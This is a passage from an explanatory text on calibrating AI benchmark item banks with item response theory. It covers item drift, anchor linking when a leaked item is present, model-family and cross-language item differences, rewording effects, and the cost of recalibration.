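The models were small, compressed to save memory, and limited to 64 tokens per answer, so some of the swings may come from the test conditions. Fan and colleagues also kept only totals, so nobody can check which items changed. Their results are a good reason to retest every new version, but they don't show how quickly an item bank goes out of date.

A total score can also hide gains and losses that partly cancel out. If an updated model gets 7 percent of the questions newly right and 5 percent newly wrong, its score rises by only 2 points. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) discusses such losses, which other researchers call negative flips, and cites an earlier study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent between March and June 2023. Scattered losses may be noise in individual answers, but if the same items flip for many new models, the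 items themselves have probably drifted.

ATLAS comes closest to a direct test. The average error in its ability estimates was 50% larger for models released after its calibration. Drift could explain this, but so could a shortage of items hard enough for newer models.

### Linking an old calibration to a new one

A tester can't compare two calibrations directly, because each one usually sets its zero at the average ability of the models used in it. If this year's models are on average 0.5 units more able than last year's, every unchanged item will look 0.5 units easier. To return to the old scale, the tester adds 0.5 to all the new difficulties and abilities. Psychometricians call this step linking, and they call the items used to determine the size of the shift anchors.

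Suppose nine of ten anchors look 0.5 units easier, as they should, but the tenth has leaked and looks 3 units easier. The average change is (9 × 0.5 + 3) / 10, or 0.75 units.

| | Each of the nine sound items | The leaked item |
|---|---|---|
| Change before linking | −0.50 | −3.00 |
| Change after adding 0.75 | +0.25 | −2.25 |
| Change after adding 0.50 | 0 | −2.50 |

If the tester adds 0.75, every new model's ability will be 0.25 too high on the old scale. In the earlier calculations, 95 percent accuracy required an ability of 2.94. A new model with a true ability of 2.70 would be right 93.7 percent of the time, but the tester would record 2.95 and pass it. The leaked item would change this result even if the model never answered that item, because the error is in the scale.

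A test for differential item functioning detects the leaked item. It compares two groups, here last year's models and this year's, to see whether any anchor changed more than the general shift explains. With a standard error of 0.4 per item, the nine sound anchors are each 0.6 standard errors from the average change, while the leaked one is 5.6 away. The tester drops it and recalculates the shift from the other nine as 0.5. With more precise estimates, the sound items might also look suspicious at first, because the leaked item has distorted the average. Testers therefore usually remove the worst items and repeat the check. Using the median change instead of the average would have given 0.5 immediately.

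All these methods depend on most of the anchors being sound. If six of the ten had leaked, the median change would be 3, and the four sound items would appear to have become 2.5 units harder. The company can't tell from the answers alone which group moved, so it needs some anchors that it has good reason to believe are still secret, for example because it has given them only to models running on its own computers.

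*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) explains that carrying over each item's old parameters requires every reused item to be unchanged, whereas linking requires only that the anchors stay stable as a group. An anchor that becomes 0.3 easier does no harm if another becomes 0.3 harder. Leaks don't cancel out like this, because they all make items easier. The paper's method gives more weight to anchors with more answers and drops any whose estimates haven't settled.

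### Models as anchors

Scales can also be linked through the language models that take the tests, which is rarely possible with human test-takers. Li and colleagues calibrated ATLAS in separate blocks of items and linked the blocks through the models, since every model had answered every item. The company could do the same across years by keeping a set of open models and giving them its new questions. Unlike a pupil, a stored model doesn't learn anything between one year's test and the next. It also can't have memorized questions written after it was trained.

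Old models may be too weak to calibrate hard new items, because they will all get them wrong. The opposite problem is having too few items near the level of an unusually strong or weak new model. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) addresses this by generating more of these items and linking them to the existing scale.

Linking through only a few models can also miss a change in the scale's units. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared two versions of the time horizon published by METR, an independent evaluator. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes 50% of the time. For the seven systems measured on both versions, each doubling on the old version corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. Adding a constant to the logarithms could not correct for this stretch in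 the scale.

The slope was 1.21, but with so few systems, the 95 percent interval ran from 1.02 to 1.39. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10 percent stretch would take 23 to 31 systems in common, unless the tester deliberately chose them to cover a wide range of ability. An unnoticed stretch matters most for strong models. If the new scale were stretched by 20 percent around zero, a model with an old-scale ability of 2.5 would appear to have 3.0. The company would expect it to be right 95 percent of the time, when the correct figure is 92.

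### Items that favour one family of models

An item can keep the same average difficulty for years and still be easier for Qwen models than for Llama models of equal ability. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for such items in five benchmarks, using answers from thousands of open models in five families. They split the models into two halves, keeping each uploader's models together.

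Between 32 and 39 percent of the items in the top fifth for family differences in one half were also in the top fifth in the other half, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. Some of the differences are therefore real, but many of the items were probably flagged because of noise.

Zheng and Yang then rescored the models on the half of the items with the smallest differences between model families, keeping the same mix of subjects and difficulties. Overall rankings barely changed. But among pairs of models from different families that originally scored within one percentage point of each other, 31 to 47 percent changed order on four of the five benchmarks, compared with only 11 to 25 percent when the models were rescored on random halves of the items. On the fifth, WinoGrande, about the same share changed order with either method.

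No family gained on every benchmark, so the company can't correct for this by adding a point to one family's scores. Reading the items may not help either. Zheng and Yang had two language models label the content of the flagged items and of similar unflagged ones, and found no broad type of content that reliably distinguished the two groups.

A sound item can also show a difference between model families. If one developer trained its models on more medical text, they may do better on drug questions than their general ability predicts. Zheng and Yang try to adjust for differences between abilities, but acknowledge that some may remain. The company should not delete a sound pharmacology question just because one family does badly on it, since a user may ask the same thing.

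### The same item in another language

Translation allows a cleaner test, because the same models can answer the same items in each language. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 open models 250 grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages and 400 MMLU questions in seven. They calibrated the items separately in each language. The table shows the average correlation between languages for each item parameter in the three-parameter model.

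| Parameter | Mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Guessing | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Discrimination | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Difficulty is the most stable of the three, but with a correlation of 0.5, item difficulties still change a great deal. Discrimination hardly carries over. Sampling noise doesn't seem to be the main reason, since Dhar and colleagues found strong agreement between the two halves when they split the models within each language.

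They also used anchor items to distinguish a language being harder overall from individual items changing in difficulty. Compared with English, 48 percent of the mathematics items and 32 percent of the MMLU items changed significantly in difficulty. Among these items, the chance of a right answer moved by about 38 percentage points on average. Swahili had the highest share of changed items on MMLU, at 69 percent. Science and medical questions were more consistent across languages than business and humanities questions, which is somewhat reassuring for pharmacology.

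Item selections transferred better between languages when they were based on a simpler response model. Dhar and colleagues selected half of the MMLU items using a calibration in one language, then compared the resulting ranking of new models with the full ranking in another. The correlation was 0.88 with the Rasch model, 0.78 with the two-parameter model and 0.73 with the three-parameter model. Adaptive tests rely most on the discrimination parameter, which gives them much of their efficiency but transfers worst. All the language models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and stronger ones may handle translations more evenly.

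These results also cast doubt on studies that assign an item the same difficulty in every language, as *The Masked Advantage* (2026) does. Under that assumption, an awkward translation looks like a model's lack of ability in the language.

Standard checks can fail when languages differ a lot. The Mantel–Haenszel test, a common test for differential item functioning, compares test-takers from two groups who have the same total score. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), the test gave no result for about 32 percent of item-language combinations because too few scores could be matched. A company with users in several languages would do better to calibrate each language separately or take a random sample in each.

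### The same item in different words

Even within one language, changing the wording can change the item. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 1,500 problems from GSM8K, MMLU and a harder mathematics set. A second model checked that the answer stayed the same. This left about 20 versions of each problem, which eight open models then answered.

Phi-4, a Microsoft model, got 93.4 percent of the GSM8K problems right in their original wording, but only 38.2 percent right in every version. Getting every version right is a very strict standard. A model with a 4.4 percent chance of failing each rewording, independently of the others, would get all 20 right only about 41 percent of the time. Phi-4's users would see accuracy much closer to the average over versions than to 38.2 percent.

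Thakur and colleagues also found that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, while weak models often gain more than they lose. Much of this is because a model that is right 93 percent of the time can gain at most 7 points.

The most useful finding for calibration is that the models largely agreed on which kinds of rewording lowered their accuracy most. Retelling a problem for an artist or a chef was among the more damaging kinds. The models would not have agreed if rewording had confused each one at random. Rewording seems to make an item harder for models in general, although no person checked the rewordings, so some may have become ambiguous.

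The company therefore has to recalibrate a leaked item after rewording it, even if the new wording stops models from reciting the answer.

### What recalibration costs

If the company has 300 private questions in each of its forty domains, calibrating all 12,000 on 200 models takes 2.4 million answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the company would do instead.

| Alternative to an adaptive test of 36 questions | Questions saved per model, forty domains | Models tested before calibration pays off |
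|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions per domain | 38,560 | 62 |
| Random sample of 203 | 6,680 | 359 |
| Wald's test, 95 against 85 percent, about 52 | 640 | 3,750 |

The savings of 97 to 99 percent that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report for several safety benchmarks must also be weighed against their calibration, which took about a million answers. Even if the same saving applied to the whole suite, another 196 models would have to take the short tests to save that many answers. Zhuang and colleagues put the cost of HELM at about $10,000 per model, and at that rate calibrating the whole collection from scratch on 200 models would cost around $2 million.

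Checking for drift takes far fewer answers than recalibrating from scratch. Giving 20 anchors per domain to 30 new models takes 24,000 answers. Compared with random samples of 203 items, adaptive testing would save the company that many answers after four models. With 30 models, the check would detect a leak that made an item 3 units easier, but it would usually miss a change of 0.5 units in a single item. It would not cover the other 280 items in each domain.

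The company's ordinary tests would not fill that gap. If it tests four models a year with 36 questions per domain, a typical item in a bank of 300 gets one answer about every two years. At that rate, it would also take 90 years for the savings over random samples to make up for the original calibration. A leaderboard that tests 400 new models a year could make up for it in the first year, if it can keep its items out of the models' training data.
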